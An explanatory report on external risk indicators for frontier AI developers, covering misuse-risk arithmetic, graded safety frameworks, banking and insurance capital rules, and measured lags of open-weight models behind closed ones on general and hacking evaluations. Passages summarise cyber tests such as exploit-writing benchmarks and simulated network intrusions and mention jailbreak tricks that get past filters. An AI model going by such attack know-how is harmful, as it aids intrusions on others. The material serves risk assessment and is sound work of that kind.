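# External risk indicators for frontier AI developers: open-weight parity, threat actors, regulation and societal defences

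## What external risk indicators are and how little developers use them

An external risk indicator measures conditions outside an AI developer's control that affect how risky its models are. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, assess the dangers of those models mainly by testing what the models can do. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what other tools they can get and how well everyone else can protect themselves. Tests of the model can't detect changes in these conditions.

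Suppose a company releases a model in January that is fairly good at finding flaws in software, and changes neither the model nor its filters for the rest of the year. In May a hobbyist publishes free scaffolding, which is software that lets the model run its own code, read the error messages and try again. The model can now manage break-ins that used to be too hard for it. In September the makers of the most attacked programs start shipping repairs within days instead of months, so many of the flaws the model finds are fixed before anyone tries to exploit them. Although the model itself never changed, it was more dangerous in June than in January, and by December it may well be less dangerous than when it was released.

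Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new attack methods or better scaffolding can make updated safeguards necessary "even if model capabilities remain constant". This would be familiar to risk managers in other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the steps of ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. In the first step, before identifying any risks, an organisation is supposed to consider the external context, including who will use the system downstream and which social, economic or political conditions surround it.

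### Five factors in misuse risk

A threat actor is a person, group or state that tries to cause harm with or to AI systems. For harm that threat actors do with a model, a rough calculation needs five quantities:

expected harm per year = N × p × H × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of actors who make an attempt in a year, p is the chance that each would succeed with the tools available if nobody tried to stop them, and H is the harm done by one success. The developer's safeguards (its own measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of its models) stop a share s of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Societal defences (protections that others run, such as software patching, DNA-synthesis screening and disease surveillance) stop a share d of the rest.

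The formula is a coarse version of what specialists recommend. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers break each path to harm into steps and have experts estimate the probability of each. For instance, they would ask which hacking task a language model would have to perform before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. The formula's five factors cannot replace this analysis, but they are enough to track which factors change and who changes them.

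Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 actors try to misuse the January model each year, each with a 1% chance of success before any safeguards or defences. One success costs $100 million, safeguards stop half of the would-be successes, and societal defences stop half of the rest. Expected harm is then $50 million a year. Even if the company does nothing, that figure changes over the year. The scaffolding in May raises each actor's chance of success, p, to 3%, which triples expected harm to $150 million. The faster repairs in September raise the share stopped by societal defences, d, from 50% to 90%, which reduces expected harm to $30 million.

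| Factor | Who controls it | What could move it while the model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| N, willing actors | Almost entirely others | A war, a newly profitable kind of fraud, a wave of arrests |
| p, chance of success with available tools | Shared: the developer decides what its own model can do, others decide the rest | Free scaffolding, or a capable model that anyone can download |
| H, harm per success | Mostly others | Many hospitals moving to the same supplier's software |
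| s, share stopped by safeguards | The developer | A newly published trick for getting past the filters |
| d, share stopped by societal defences | Mostly others, though a developer can help | Faster patching, or stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA |

The developer directly controls only one of the five factors, and attackers can influence even that one. The developer affects p through uplift, the increase in a threat actor's chance of success that a model provides. The rest of p is the chance the actor would have had anyway, using a search engine, a hired expert or another developer's model.

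Multiplying the factors also treats them as more independent than they are. Suppose the filters turn an attacker away, and the attacker then downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) that works just as well. The developer counts the attempt towards s, but it still goes ahead. The arrival of such a model raises the danger in the world while reducing the developer's marginal risk, which is the difference that its own model makes to that danger. A developer that looks only at marginal risk will conclude that it can relax.

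### From an indicator to a required response

A measurement of the outside world is of little use to a company until it affects a decision. The main documents here are the public safety framework and the internal risk register. The framework is a developer's policy on catastrophic risk, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The register lists the company's risks, each with an owner, a rating (for example low, moderate or high) and planned responses. Campos and colleagues suggest giving each risk two ratings, one before safeguards and one after. An entry for the January model might name the head of security as owner of the risk of cyberattack, rate that risk high before safeguards and moderate after, and list the measurements behind both ratings.

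Those measurements are of two kinds. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, with a threshold that triggers a response. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, with a level it must reach. The thresholds are paired, so if a KRI reaches its threshold, the corresponding KCI must reach its own. Campos and colleagues say that if the company can't meet the KCI threshold, it must pause development until it can.

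Their explicitly fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises used to score language models. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, the company must maintain "security level 3", a step on a published scale of how well a developer protects its models against theft. The pairing is meant to keep the yearly chance of some $500 million in economic damage below 1%. This limit is the risk tolerance, the most risk that the company (or, as the authors would prefer, a regulator) will accept. Setting any two of the risk tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold determines the third. In practice, developers have few strong safeguards to choose from, so the KCI is often a given and they have to limit the model's capability instead. The authors admit that nobody can yet calculate such links with much confidence.

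The pairing of a 60% Cybench score with level 3 depends on a set of probabilities about the world, including how many thieves there are, how skilled they are and what they could do with a stolen model. If the number of thieves triples, level 3 no longer keeps the risk under 1%, even though the Cybench score has not changed. So even a company that wants to tie its triggers to capability alone can use external indicators to see when its pairings of scores and levels are out of date.

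Campos and colleagues go further and want some external measures to act as triggers. They write that developers should monitor external KRIs as well as internal ones, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime or changes in the tools and scaffolding used with the models. Real-world security incidents after release could also cross a threshold and trigger new safeguards. They give no numbers for this, but such a rule might require that jailbreak attempts fail 99% of the time once investigators attribute more than twenty successful intrusions in a quarter to help from language models. The figure of twenty is invented, and a real company would have to justify its own threshold and decide who does the attributing. A developer can run Cybench whenever it likes, but it depends on others for intrusion counts, which arrive late and incomplete. That is a fair reason to put capability first,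 as Campos and colleagues do when they call it the most important KRI, but it hardly justifies ignoring external indicators.

### What twelve safety frameworks contain

Most companies do leave it out, at least in their published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They used 65 criteria taken from the framework of Campos and colleagues. Three people co-wrote both papers, so the criteria and the grading are not independent of each other. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as the assessment discloses.

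Each criterion has a checklist, on which a company's text scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means that the text does not mention the matter, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 25% that it partly addresses it, and 50% that it sets out a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher first scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked all the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

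One of the 65 criteria is whether a company's key risk indicators (KRIs) also track changes in the level of risk outside the company. For full marks, a framework needs measurable indicators other than capability tests that trigger suitable key control indicators (KCIs). The checklist's examples include more use of AI in successful cyberattacks and improved scaffolding. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, Naver, OpenAI and xAI scored 0%, and Cohere, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 10%.

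Meta got 25%. In deciding how much a model helps an attacker, it may consider what the attack would cost and whether the attacker could get computers, restricted materials or a laboratory. It adds in a footnote that money may become less of an obstacle as training and adapting models gets cheaper, and that it will take account of this. Stelling and colleagues give partial credit because the judgement rests on more than the model's abilities, and withhold the rest because no threshold sets off a response. (They are not quite consistent here. Their summary of Meta calls it the only company to monitor risk levels beyond its models' capabilities, yet they mark Google DeepMind higher.)

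Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%. The company says that it may test more often, or lower the score that triggers an alarm, if rapid progress makes its safety margin too small. It also consults what it calls "model independent information", and may consider how often people have attempted related misuse, and how severe the results were, when judging whether safeguards are adequate. Stelling and colleagues would give a higher score only if all this were tied to a measurable indicator with a specific threshold.

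Even Google DeepMind's 50% looks generous under a stricter definition that counts only indicators outside the developer's control. Part of the credit is for tracking how fast its own machine-learning research is speeding up, which is useful to know but largely within its control. The record of past misuse is external, and it can justify stronger safeguards if attempts are frequent or weaker ones if they are rare. But another passage that Stelling and colleagues quote in support of the score can only justify weaker safeguards, because it lets the company count its release as adding little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. They mark the company down for the same idea under another criterion because it ties safety standards to what rivals do, so a high score for tracking external indicators does not show that the tracking improves safety.

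The grades cover only what companies write in their frameworks. A company that closely follows criminal use of its models but doesn't mention this in its framework would score zero. Amazon scores 0% because its KRIs refer only to what its models can do, although the same document promises to work with governments, outside experts and other companies so that its thresholds keep up with evolving threats. Someone at Amazon is presumably following those threats, but the framework lacks a measurement that would oblige the company to act. Grades could also overstate what a company does. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report on test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them, so a written promise to monitor the threat landscape would not prove that anybody was monitoring it. Stelling and colleagues accept both limits, and add that reasonable graders could disagree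 about where 25% ends and 50% begins.

Their own weighting also reflects how minor the subject has been. The external criterion makes up 10% of the mark for KRIs and, after three more rounds of weighting, about half a percentage point of the total. A company that went from nothing to a perfect system for tracking outside conditions would raise its overall score from, say, 18% to 18.5%, so a company seeking a better grade would have little reason to start there.

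Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic's 0% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 moved away from promises to pause unilaterally, but they did not grade it. The 0% therefore does not apply to Anthropic's current policy, and the scores for any other frameworks rewritten since the assessment may not apply either. The scores for Meta and Google DeepMind suggest that a framework earns 25 to 50% for stating that the company will take outside conditions into account. To score higher, it would have to name a measurable external indicator and commit the company to a particular response once that indicator passes a stated level.

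## How banks and insurers let outside conditions change their requirements

Supervisors have long required banks and insurers to hold capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders lose anything. Some of the rules change the required amount when conditions outside the company change. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards for banks, and its members write them into their own countries' law. Its Basel II agreement of 2004 let large banks build outside conditions into their own models of operational risk, a method the Committee has since abandoned. Basel III, from 2010, added a buffer that national authorities raise for all banks at once when lending in the whole economy grows too fast, and the Committee has kept it.

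### Operational risk and other banks' losses

The Basel II chapter *Operational Risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. Examples include a rogue trader, a hacked payment system and a flooded head office. The definition covers fines and legal settlements but excludes bad strategy and damage to reputation. Of the risks that banks hold capital against, operational risk is probably the most similar to an AI developer's, because the worst losses are rare and often involve somebody acting in bad faith.

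Under the simplest of Basel II's three methods, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its gross income. Under the most sophisticated, the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), a bank could use its own model if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate the yearly loss that the bank would exceed only one year in a thousand. No bank has a thousand years of records, so the rules, which the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) restates, required four inputs:

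- at least five years of the bank's own losses;
- losses at other banks, from public sources or an industry pool, with their causes and the size of the business where they happened;
- scenarios, in which experienced managers and risk specialists estimate how bad a rare event could be;
- "business environment and internal control factors", which are measures of conditions that change the risk before any loss appears.

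External losses are the clearest case of an outside condition. Suppose a trader at a rival bank hides his positions and loses $500 million. A bank using the AMA would check whether it has a similar trading desk. It would then either scale the loss to its own size and add it to its data on severe losses, or give the case to the people writing its scenarios. Its required capital would probably rise even though nothing had gone wrong inside the bank, because the rival's weak controls count as evidence that it could suffer a similar loss.

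The business environment factors are less external than their name suggests. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) gives as examples growth, staff turnover, new products, audit results and system downtime, nearly all of which a bank can influence. Still, the conditions for using them would suit any external risk indicator. A bank had to show that each factor drives risk, justify its weight and preferably turn it into a number that others could verify. It had to count anything that made its business riskier, such as greater complexity or volume, as well as improvements in its controls. Independent reviewers had to see the reasons for every adjustment, and over time the bank had to compare the results with actual losses.

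Many banks used scorecards to adjust their capital requirements. In a hypothetical example, a model puts the capital for a payments division at $200 million. The division's scorecard covers staff turnover, failed audits and hours of downtime, and if the score worsens by a set amount, the bank adds 10%, raising the capital to $220 million. It is hard to explain why the increase should be 10% rather than 3% or 30%. According to the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2006), most banks had ways to capture these factors, but few could substantiate their effect on capital.

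Two years later the Committee surveyed 42 banks that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it. All 42 used the factors to manage risk, and 69% fed them indirectly into their calculations, for example by showing them to the people writing scenarios. Only 14% let them directly change the bank's total capital, although the survey's counts are slightly inconsistent, since ten banks (24%) put a figure on the factors' direct contribution. The median contribution among those ten was 11% of operational risk capital, compared with 37% for external losses among the 17 banks that used them directly. Banks gave much more weight to their peers' losses than to the factors, which nobody had managed to link to losses.

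Insurance could also reduce a bank's operational risk capital requirement, by at most 20%. The insurer had to be an independent company rated at least A, and a policy with 90 days or less to run did not count.

This freedom made the results hard to compare. Some banks relied almost entirely on scenarios, while others relied on their own loss history. The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Operational Risk* (2010) put the typical AMA bank's capital at 10.8% of gross income, below the 15% of the simplest method. AMA banks also recorded more losses above €100,000 than other banks, even relative to their size. The Committee thought that greater complexity and better record-keeping might explain some of that difference, so the figures don't prove that the models were too lenient. But outsiders could not easily tell whether a low capital figure came from good management or from convenient assumptions.

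In December 2017 the Committee's final Basel III standard replaced the banks' own models with a single formula. The Committee had concluded that the models were too complex and that their results varied too much from bank to bank. The new formula multiplies a charge based on the bank's size by a factor based on its own losses over ten years, though a country may ignore the loss factor. Other banks' losses, scenarios and business environment factors no longer affect the minimum.

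### The countercyclical capital buffer

A national authority sets the countercyclical capital buffer, and banks have no say in its size. Banking crises have often followed years in which households and companies borrowed unusually heavily. In its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the Basel Committee therefore asks each country to compare private borrowing with the size of the economy, and to make banks build up extra capital while borrowing is far above its usual level.

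The calculation starts with the credit-to-GDP ratio, which is all borrowing by households and non-financial companies as a percentage of annual economic output. A statistical filter then estimates the ratio's long-term trend, using only data that would have been available at the time. The difference between the ratio and its trend is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points, and the guide converts the gap into a buffer:

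- gap of 2 or less: buffer = 0
- gap between 2 and 10: buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8
- gap of 10 or more: buffer = 2.5%

These percentages are shares of risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. A gap of 6 points gives 2.5% × 4/8 = 1.25%, so a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £2.5 billion of capital.

The Committee's own example uses British data. The last column below applies the formula to its figures.

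| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Guide buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, second | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The guide would have started requiring extra capital three years before Britain's banking crisis, which began in the third quarter of 2007, and would have first reached its maximum a year before the crisis. This result is less impressive because the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by checking which values would have built up buffers before past crises, including this one. The guide did much worse in Germany, where the gap averaged about 11 points below zero in the year before the crisis. The Committee classes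 the German crisis as one driven by international exposures, which a measure of borrowing inside Germany could hardly have picked up. The guide would have required extra capital from German banks in the late 1990s, before a period of severe strain in the early 2000s that did not become a full crisis.

The Committee had compared the gap with several other warning signs, including property prices, bank profits and bank losses. Losses were a poor warning sign because they are low in good times, whether the boom is mild or reckless. A rule that built up capital whenever losses were absent would require very high buffers early in every expansion. AI developers have a similar problem with incident counts, because a year without a catastrophe could mean that the danger is small or that it is large and hasn't yet materialised.

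The guide is also poor at showing when to let banks use the buffer. In early 2009, well into the crisis, the gap was still widening, partly because GDP was falling. An authority that followed the guide would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks needed the capital to cover losses and keep lending. The Committee therefore tells authorities to use judgement and look at other evidence, such as asset prices and the interest rates that banks and companies pay to borrow. They can depart from the guide, but must explain their decision publicly. Cuts to the buffer take effect at once. Authorities announce increases up to twelve months ahead to give banks time to raise the capital.

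The release of buffers was first widely tested in 2020, when many countries cut theirs as Covid-19 spread. The Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to 0% in March. Other countries had nothing to cut because their rates were already zero. An authority that waits for a credit boom before building a buffer has none to release if a shock such as a pandemic comes first.

This experience strengthened the case for a positive neutral rate, which is a buffer above zero that banks hold even when risks are neither subdued nor elevated. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* supports voluntary adoption. One reason is that banks may hesitate to use other buffers in a crisis but may be more willing to use capital that an authority has explicitly released. The Basel Committee (2024) reported that a growing number of countries had adopted such a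 rate. A high credit gap can still raise the buffer, but a low one no longer reduces it to zero.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* groups criticisms of the gap into doubts that it suits the buffer's purpose, doubts that it predicts crises well, especially in emerging economies, and problems with measuring it. The paper accepts many of these criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

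In the British data, the trend follows the ratio upwards, so a long boom raises the level of borrowing needed to trigger the guide. Borrowing of about 112% of GDP would have triggered it in early 1999, but by mid-2009 it would have taken about 152%. Any indicator that measures risk relative to recent conditions has this weakness. If an AI developer compares its model only with its rivals' releases from last quarter, all of the models can become far more dangerous while the difference between them stays at zero.

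### Insurers' own assessments and the charge on shares

Since 2016, insurers in the European Union have worked under rules called Solvency II. Most use a standard formula to calculate their required capital. Each insurer must also carry out an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which it checks whether that formula fits its business. It estimates how much capital it needs given its own risks, its strategy and the risk limits its board has approved. It must also consider how the economic and financial environment might change those risks. Insurers normally do this once a year, and again without delay if their risks change significantly.

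Suppose an insurer covers 300 hospitals against fire and business interruption. Its staff notice that ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's computers and demand payment, have begun to attack hospitals, and that 120 of the 300 use the same supplier for patient records. The insurer has never paid a claim of this kind, but its emerging-risk monitoring covers dangers too new to appear in claims data. Staff would write down how such an attack could lead to claims and estimate the cost if all 120 hospitals closed for a week. The insurer might then buy reinsurance, change the wording of its policies or hold more capital.

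The assessment goes to the supervisor but does not set the legal requirement. If the supervisor finds that the insurer's risks differ significantly from what the standard formula assumes, it can impose a capital add-on. An AI developer could do something fairly similar with evidence about outside conditions that is too limited for a numerical trigger. The developer can be required to examine that evidence and explain its conclusion. One difference is that the insurer has to convince a supervisor with the power to disagree.

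Solvency II does use a numerical trigger for share prices. An insurer that owns shares must hold capital against a fall in their value, and for shares listed in developed countries the basic charge is 39% of that value. A fixed charge can be procyclical, meaning that it makes booms and busts worse. When prices fall, insurers lose capital, some sell shares to get back within the rules, and the selling pushes prices down further. According to Insurance Sweden, a trade body, the purpose of the symmetric adjustment is to limit this kind of behaviour. It raises the charge when prices are high compared with the past three years and lowers it when they are low:

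adjustment = ½ × (percentage by which the share index is above its three-year average − 8%)

If the index stands 20% above its average, the adjustment is half of 12%, or 6 percentage points, and the charge rises from 39% to 45%. An insurer with €100 million of such shares needs €45 million against them, before any reduction because its different risks are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. If the index stands 20% below its average, the formula gives minus 14 points, but the law limits the adjustment to 10 points in either direction, so the charge falls only to 29%.

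That corridor of plus or minus 10 points still applies in October 2026 but is about to widen. The draft rules set the new limits at plus or minus 13 points, according to *Proposed Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Milliman. The revised rules apply from 30 January 2027, according to the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), which calculates the adjustment and publishes it every month. With the wider corridor and the same basic charge, the insurer in the example would hold €26 million after the fall in prices instead of €29 million.

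Insurance Sweden objects to applying the adjustment to unit-linked policies, where the customer chooses the investments and bears the losses. The insurer doesn't decide when to sell the shares, so the adjustment can't steady its behaviour and only makes its financial position more volatile. A wider corridor will make this worse. Even a sound external indicator can do harm if a rule applies it to a company that doesn't control the behaviour the rule is meant to steady.

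### Requirements that rise when everyone takes more risk

Both the countercyclical buffer and the symmetric adjustment raise requirements while the market as a whole is taking on more risk. A bank that has lent cautiously throughout a boom must hold the same extra percentage against its loans as a bank whose lending drove the boom. The Basel Committee also counts borrowing from lenders outside the banking system, because banks can suffer from a credit boom "even if they have not directly driven its growth". Counting this borrowing also removes the reward for moving loans to companies that the rules don't cover, since those loans still raise the buffer.

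A bank gets no reduction in its capital requirement just because a competitor would make the same risky loan, though that could well be true of any single loan. Instead, the rules are meant to make the competitor hold the extra capital too. Under an arrangement called reciprocity, a foreign bank lending into a country has to apply that country's buffer to those loans. If 60% of a bank's lending is in a country with a buffer of 1.25% and the rest is in countries with none, its own buffer is 0.75%. The bank's home authority may require a larger buffer than the host country does, but not a smaller one. The Committee wanted to stop fear of foreign competition from discouraging countries from using the buffer, and to stop foreign banks from expanding their lending where domestic banks had cut back.

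By the same logic, an AI developer would raise its rating of the danger of misuse when someone else releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because conditions have become more dangerous regardless of who caused the change. A developer that relaxed its requirements instead would be acting procyclically, and the next developer could cite that lower standard as another outside condition that justifies relaxing its own.

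The precedent is less useful for deciding what the developer should then do. A bank's capital protects the bank, and each pound is worth more to it in a dangerous boom. A developer's filters mainly protect other people, and attackers can now use other models, so the developer can argue that its filters have become less useful even though the danger has risen. The banking rules don't help answer this argument, because a bank's capital doesn't lose its value when a competitor holds less.

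### What does not carry over to AI

The Committee could test its credit gap against dozens of banking crises, with data on some countries going back to the 1970s. Operational risk modellers had records of thousands of small losses and a fair number of very large ones. Nobody has a comparable record for the catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so developers cannot choose thresholds for an AI indicator by checking which values would have given three years' warning. Even with their loss records, most banks could not say how much capital to add when the business environment worsened, so a developer that claims such precision should expect some scepticism.

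The buffer also depends on a public authority that sets the rate, publishes its reasons and can make every bank comply. A developer that writes its own safety framework and rates its own models is closer to a bank under the AMA, the approach the Committee gave up on, except that the bank needed a supervisor to approve its risk model and the developer does not. The case for letting outside conditions lower a rating is especially weak here, because the company that benefits from the lower rating also chooses and interprets the indicator.

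Capital also has the advantage of a common unit. If an authority asks for 1.25% instead of 1%, every bank knows what that means, and an auditor can check it. AI safeguards have no equivalent unit, and there is no accepted way to compare an improvement in filters with an improvement in security against model theft. Developers also have few strong safeguards to choose from, so they will more often have to respond to an external indicator by adding a whole new measure than by making a slight adjustment. This makes a false alarm more burdensome and gives developers more reason to dispute the signal.

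Releasing the buffer also has no good counterpart for AI developers. Banks build up capital in good times so that they can draw on it in bad ones, which is why supervisors lower the requirement during a crisis. Safeguards don't get used up in this way. If criminals suddenly begin to misuse models on a large scale, a developer gains nothing by switching off its filters and has reason to tighten them.

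## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

AI developers have no external risk indicator as settled as the credit-to-GDP gap, which national authorities can calculate from official statistics before they set a bank buffer. The indicator with the most published measurements is probably the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. A closed model is one that people can use only through services its developer controls. Measurements of the lag disagree widely. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, estimates range from two months or less to almost seven months.

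### Calculating a lag

An open-weight model's lag is how long before its release a closed model first scored at least as high on an index of capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models across several years. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

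The lag between open-weight and closed models grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops, so lags measured on release day are low points. Raschka counts a release-day lag of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026.

The difference can also be measured in points. If the best closed score rises at a steady rate, then

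lag in years ≈ gap in points / points gained per year

If an index's frontier (the best score so far) rises about 14.5 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lag of 5/14.5 = 0.34 years, or about four months. The frontier rises in jumps, when companies release new models, so the formula works better for averages over several months than for any one day. It is also useful for checking published figures.

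### How a statistical rule turns six months into four

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the most cited estimates. In 2024 it put the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). It then built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January 2026, and an average gap of 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

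These two numbers don't fit together very well. At 14.5 points a year, 8 points should take about six and a half months. Most of the difference comes from Edwards and Emberson's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

Every score on the index is an estimate, so Edwards and Emberson resample the benchmark results many times and recalculate all the scores each time. They count an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they take the best open-weight model and find the latest date on which it would have been level with the frontier. The four-month lag is the average gap between those two dates. They say the lag would be six months if the open-weight model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's.

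Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has a central score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Google had released Gemini 3 Pro five months earlier, and by 28 May the lag on central scores was more than six months. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could well be as good as Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. Under the 5% rule, this uncertainty counts in Kimi K2.6's favour.

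Under this rule, the less evaluators know about an open-weight model, the wider the range around its score and the more easily it passes, so limited testing tends to shorten the measured lag. This is defensible in a warning system, where a late alarm is worse than an early one. However, a difference between Epoch's four-month figure and one based on central scores does not by itself show that the lag has changed.

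Comparing point gaps from different years is also unreliable. In October 2025 Epoch put the average gap at 7 points and said this was similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Its 2026 table puts those two models less than 3 points apart. The rise from 7 points to 8 is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

Edwards and Emberson also think their method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. A developer can partly correct for unreleased models by measuring the lag from the day its own model reached a score internally instead of the day it was released.

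### General ability and dangerous abilities

A general index may be a poor guide to any of the particular risks that developers rate, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

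One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technically minded beginner could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 would normally require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

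The other tests simulate attacks on whole networks. One, called The Last Ones, requires a model to complete 32 steps through a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore be more than seven months, which is outside AISI's overall finding of 4 to 7 months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

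The lag on hacking ranged from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have shrunk. AISI warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from it, so a developer can't use the 4 to 7 months in its entry for biological weapons.

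The US government's counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and general ability. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A developer relying on the six-month gap would have expected its hacking capabilities to become freely available two months later than they did.

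Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern, doing worse on cyber tests than on Raschka's general index. On the index, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If that happened on 27 July 2026, as Moonshot had planned, the closed model it matched was GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, it was well behind the best closed models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model has to turn each into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 41% a few weeks earlier. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the most capable models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

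So there is no standard correction that turns a general lag into one for hacking. Nor is it obvious which hacking result matters most. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable closed models. But in one of its ten runs it completed the whole attack. The best closed models did so in six or seven runs out of ten. Measured by average progress or reliability, Kimi K3 is still behind, but an attacker who can try again may need only one success. (The simulated network is easier than most real ones, since nobody defends it and setting off alarms costs the attacker nothing.)

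Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate, using a version of Epoch's index built for hacking. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that index, matches the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. News coverage can confuse hacking ability with general ability. For example, in November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described what appears to be the same finding as a gap "in intelligence".

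There is much less evidence for biology and chemistry. Concordia AI, an organisation that runs a monitoring platform in China, tracks models from 15 developers for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control over AI. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 found open-weight and closed models broadly similar in capability and safety, with open-weight models scoring notably lower only in biology. The report compares whole populations of models, and its figures can't be converted into a lag. A developer is concerned with the most capable models, which Concordia AI says were mostly closed.

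The lag between open-weight and closed models is only a relative measure, so a developer also needs to track the level of danger. Concordia AI's risk index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves. In one year, the highest value for any model rose by 38% in biology and 31% in hacking.

### Benchmarks that flatter open-weight models

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading closed models, with abilities similar to GPT-5's. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of about two months. Both sets of results may be accurate, because DeepSeek chose its own benchmarks and CAISI used different ones that it had fixed in advance.

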